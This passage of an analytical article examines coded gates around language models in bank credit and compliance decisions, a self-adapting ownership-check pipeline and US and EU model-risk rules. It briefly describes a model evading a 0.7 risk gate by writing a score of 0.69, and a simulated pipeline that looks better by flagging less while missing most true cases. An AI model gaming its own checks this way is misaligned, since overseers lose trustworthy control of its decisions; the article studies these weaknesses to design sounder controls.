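| Completeness of the file below 0.15 | Defer |
| Money-laundering flag and risk score above 0.7 | Decline |
| Insider flag | Escalate |
| At least two severe flags and risk score above 0.6 | Decline |
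| After the model: completeness below 0.3 | Defer, or escalate if the risk score is above 0.7 |

The outcome depends on the order of the gates as well as their thresholds. With a money-laundering flag and a risk score of 0.75, the gates decline a $900,000 transaction but send a $1.1 million one to a person. This may be deliberate, since a large case can deserve human attention, but the owner of the gates has to approve their order as well as the thresholds.

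The mechanical condition has three further controls. Code rejects arguments that are too short or repetitive and escalates the case after two failed retries. The system generates three candidate decisions before the model scores them, so the model can't leave one out. It also fixes the random seed used to generate the candidates in advance and hides it from the model during scoring.

The researchers invented 300 cases, with 60 each of credit approvals, fraud alerts, sanctions screening, money-laundering reviews and concentration risk. They ran every case under both policies in ordinary conditions and under three kinds of stress, for 2,400 decisions in all.

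Besides accuracy, the study measured whether a deferral would help the person who has to resolve it. A useful deferral names what is missing, explains why it matters and states what would settle the case. An empty one might only mention "the complexity of the situation". Each deferral earns points on a checklist for features such as naming a flag or including a number, and counts as empty if it scores below 0.3 for either detail or explanation.

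| Condition | Accuracy: text | Accuracy: mechanical | Empty deferrals: text | Empty deferrals: mechanical |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 42.2% | 90.9% | 27.3% | 7.4% |
| Risk scores shifted, mostly upwards | 42.1% | 86.8% | 50.0% | 13.5% |
| Information removed | 33.1% | 38.8% | 45.3% | 8.8% |
| Cases moved close to the thresholds | 33.9% | 63.6% | 46.5% | 25.6% |

In ordinary conditions, the gain in accuracy is far too large to be due to chance. The fall in empty deferrals could be due to chance (adjusted p = 0.16), because the model deferred few cases in the text condition.

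### Do governance and accuracy come apart?

The researchers' main claim is that governance quality and task accuracy are separate, and that a bank measuring only accuracy would miss governance failures. They base this on the third row. When they removed information, the mechanical system's accuracy fell sharply, but the average information score of its deferrals rose from 0.77 to 0.85, its best result.

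Two scoring choices produce much of this pattern. First, every deferral written by a gate automatically gets full marks, because its template includes the threshold and what would resolve the case. Removing information cut the average completeness from 0.52 to about 0.26, below the last gate's cutoff of 0.3, so many more cases would have received a templated deferral. Second, the researchers fixed the correct answers before they removed the information. If the full file justified approval, deferring the incomplete one counted as a mistake, even though a bank might want it deferred.

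Measuring whether a reviewer can use a deferral still makes sense, and accuracy doesn't measure it. But the gates didn't improve the deferrals that the model wrote itself. About 41% of these were empty in the mechanical condition, compared with 27.3% in the text condition.

The gates may not explain the whole gain in accuracy either. They decided 32.7% of the ordinary cases, while accuracy rose by 48.7 percentage points. If the accuracy figure covers all 300 cases, at least 16 points must have come from something else, perhaps the separate candidates or the checks on arguments. The researchers switched off the argument check, the separate candidates, the hidden seed and the option to defer, one at a time, to try to isolate the effect of each. They never switched off the gates as a whole, so we can't tell from the experiment how much the gates contributed.

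The model also remained sensitive to wording. When the researchers reordered the fields and softened the language about risk, the decision changed in 33.3% of cases in the text condition and 26.0% in the mechanical condition. Wording does not affect the gates, so the changes in the mechanical condition came from the two-thirds of cases left to the model, where about 39% of decisions changed.

### Where the risk score comes from

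Five of the seven gates that run before the model depend on a risk score between 0 and 1. In the experiment, a random number generator supplied the score, and the correct answers depended on the same number, so the score was right by definition in ordinary conditions. In a bank, the score would come from a statistical model, a vendor or an analyst, any of which can be wrong.

The stress tests give some idea of how well the gates work when the scores are wrong, because the correct answers were still based on the original scores. Shifting the scores by up to 0.15 lowered the mechanical system's accuracy by about four points. Replacing 60% of them with values close to a threshold, while also setting completeness close to its own threshold, lowered it by 27 points. Most of the smaller shifts were upwards, which makes the gates stricter, but a score that is too low is more dangerous. If a $1.2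 million transfer should score 0.75 but scores 0.68, the gate for large amounts doesn't trigger, and the language model decides the case if there are no flags on it. A bank could limit the damage with a gate that ignores the score, such as one that sends every transfer above $5 million to a person.

A threshold also stops working as intended if the method of calculating the score changes. Suppose a vendor recalibrates its software so that cases that used to score 0.75 now score 0.65. The gate at 0.7 now lets them through, although nobody has edited the parameter store. The store should record which version of the score each threshold applies to, and the evaluator should reject scores from any other version.

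The gate offers little separation if the language model itself writes the risk score. The bank still sets the threshold at 0.7, but the model can avoid the gate by writing a score of 0.69.

### A pipeline that rewrites its own instructions

*The Harness as the Only Mutable Surface* (Akhtyamov, 2026), an October preprint, proposes letting a credit pipeline adapt itself when a rule changes. The software may change its instructions, its tool logic and the way it combines its checks, but not the weights of any language model. Every change must pass an admission gate, and the system records the result before applying the change.

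The test concerned one part of such a pipeline, the check on who owns a company. Under the old rule, the check raises a flag if a name search has produced a relevant hit and the person's stake through the first company in the ownership chain is at least 25%. Akhtyamov then changed the rule in one of three ways:

- The threshold rose to 30%, 40% or 50%.
- Some kinds of hit, such as minor bad press, stopped counting.
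- The threshold applied to the effective stake, which multiplies the stakes along the chain. Two links of 40% each give 0.4 × 0.4 = 16%, so an owner who exceeded 25% at the first link no longer does.

The gate compares the current version with the proposed one on past cases. Let b be the number of cases that only the new version gets right, c the number that only the old one gets right, and n the number in which that kind of error is possible. The improvement is

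g = (b − c) / n

The gate accepts the change only if the lower end of the 95% confidence interval for g is above zero and the new version gets wrong no more than 0.5% of the cases the old version got right.

One rejected proposal would have stopped treating formal designations, the most serious kind of hit, as a reason to flag anyone. Among 4,561 cases, it removed 287 false alarms and added 4, an improvement of 6.2 percentage points. But it turned 864 of 6,696 correct decisions (12.9%) into errors, because the check would have cleared designated owners.

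Akhtyamov ran 90 simulations of 23,000 alerts each, with three versions of the gate among the comparisons:

| How the system checked changes | Proposed | Admitted | Admitted changes that increased errors | Runs that ended with over 10% of flags missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full gate | 7,449 | 144 | 0 | 0 |
| Full gate, with past cases labelled under the old rule | 8,490 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Only the errors visible in recent cases | 5,353 | 550 | 309 | 49 |

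The last version failed because analysts in the simulation reviewed every flag but only 5% of cleared cases. They saw nearly all the false alarms but few of the cases the system missed, so it could appear to improve by flagging less. In one group of runs, it matched the correct rule's false-alarm rate of 2.0% while missing 79.7% of the cases it should have flagged.

The full gate admitted no harmful changes, but this is weaker evidence than it looks because Akhtyamov checked for harm on cases from the same stream, labelled by the same rule. A change that passed on one half of the cases would almost always pass on the other. In half of the runs in the hardest group, the gate also kept rejecting the exactly correct change, because the simulated noise had made more than 0.5% of past decisions wrong. Raising the tolerance from 0.5% to 1% fixed this without admitting a harmful change.

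The system cannot change the gate's criteria, but it can change the ownership threshold. It may raise the 25% threshold by up to 25 percentage points in one step, lower it by up to 15, or pick a new value when it replaces the whole check. People control the threshold indirectly. After a rule change, compliance staff write the new rule as code, which relabels the past cases, and the gate tests each proposal against those labels. The resulting threshold fits the past cases but may differ from the one in the rule. With a finer search, a threshold of 39% could pass instead of 40% if few past owners fell between the two.

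In a case like this, the bank could use a simpler design that needs no search. Once the compliance staff have written the new rule as code that turns stored case facts into "flag" or "clear", the bank could run that code as its evaluator. A search is more useful when a language model has to gather the facts first and its instructions need to change.

The experiment contained no language model. A fixed rule with 2% random errors stood in for the agent, a random search proposed the changes, and the correct replacement was always among the options. Akhtyamov also left out human approval, so the gate released each change it admitted. Adding approval should take little work, since the full gate never admitted more than four changes in a run.

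### American guidance on model risk

A 2011 letter known as SR 11-7 was US supervisors' main guidance on banks' models for 15 years. The Santander preprint still cites it, but the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), issued with two other agencies on 17 April, replaced it. The same day, *Model Risk Management* (2026) from the OCC, the regulator of national banks, withdrew the agency's 1997 guidance on credit scoring.

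The new guidance defines a model as a complex quantitative method that uses statistical, economic or financial theory to turn data into estimates. It leaves out simple arithmetic and deterministic rule-based software with no such theory behind its design or use. A footnote also excludes generative AI and agentic AI, which acts with some independence. A system like Santander's would therefore fall into three parts:

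- The language model is outside the guidance, because it is generative AI.
- The code that compares a score with 0.7 is probably outside it too, unless the bank chose the 0.7 by statistical analysis.
- The risk score is inside it if a conventional statistical model produces it.

The guidance thus covers the part that the Santander experiment assumed. It sets no enforceable requirements, and the agencies expect it to be relevant mainly to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. It describes sound practice as naming the people responsible for each stage of a model's life and having independent experts with enough standing to get the model changed challenge it. Under these practices, the owner of a risk-score threshold would explain the choice to someone who can overrule it. The Federal Reserve and the other agencies apply the same principles to values that a vendor supplies.

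The OCC's *Super Intelligence* (2026), a separate document issued on 4 November, gives bank examiners a framework for generative AI. The title is the US government's new term for AI. According to Steptoe's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework For AI And Autonomous Agents In Banking* (2026), the framework creates no new expectations for banks. A bank also doesn't need a separate risk appetite for AI, so the $40 million lending limit can apply whether or not a language model read the application.

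The framework's suggestions fit the separation fairly well. Mayer Brown's *The OCC’s Supervisory Framework For “Super Intelligence”* (2026) reports that a bank may state in testable terms what a system is allowed to do, including when it must escalate a case. The bank may also keep an inventory that names the owner of each use of AI. That owner is responsible for the whole use, so the bank would still have to record who owns the $1 million threshold inside it.

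The OCC doesn't consider a system low-risk just because it uses coded rules. For example, a simple rules-based agent that can start transactions could be riskier than a sophisticated model that only drafts internal text. The National Law Review's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Banks’ Use of “Super Intelligence”* explains that a reviewer's click isn't enough for the OCC, which also expects the reviewer to have the expertise, information and authority to reject or stop what the system proposes.

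### Credit scoring under the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act is binding, unlike the American documents. It classifies AI systems as high-risk if their purpose is to evaluate individuals' creditworthiness or establish their credit scores. A language model that helped assess personal loans would probably be covered even if code applied the cutoff, because the classification depends on the system's purpose. This provision doesn't cover the assessment of loans to companies.

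From 2 December 2027, the organisations that provide and use such systems will have to meet duties on logging, human oversight, accuracy, data and the management of changes. The Act doesn't require a named owner for each threshold, so a bank has to assign the owners itself.

The Act's rules on changes affect the owner most directly. Akhtyamov explains that a system that keeps learning may change without a new assessment if the provider described the changes at the first conformity assessment. An unforeseen change that affects compliance counts as a substantial modification. He argues that a fixed list of permitted edits and a fixed admission gate would let a provider describe its changes in advance, but no supervisor has reviewed this reading. His design also does not check for bias, which the Act requires providers to examine.

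Manual changes raise the same problem. If a bank lowers its pass mark for personal loans from 0.70 to 0.65, the owner needs to know whether the documentation allowed for the change. The provider could declare a permitted range in advance, as with the FDA's change control plans for medical devices.
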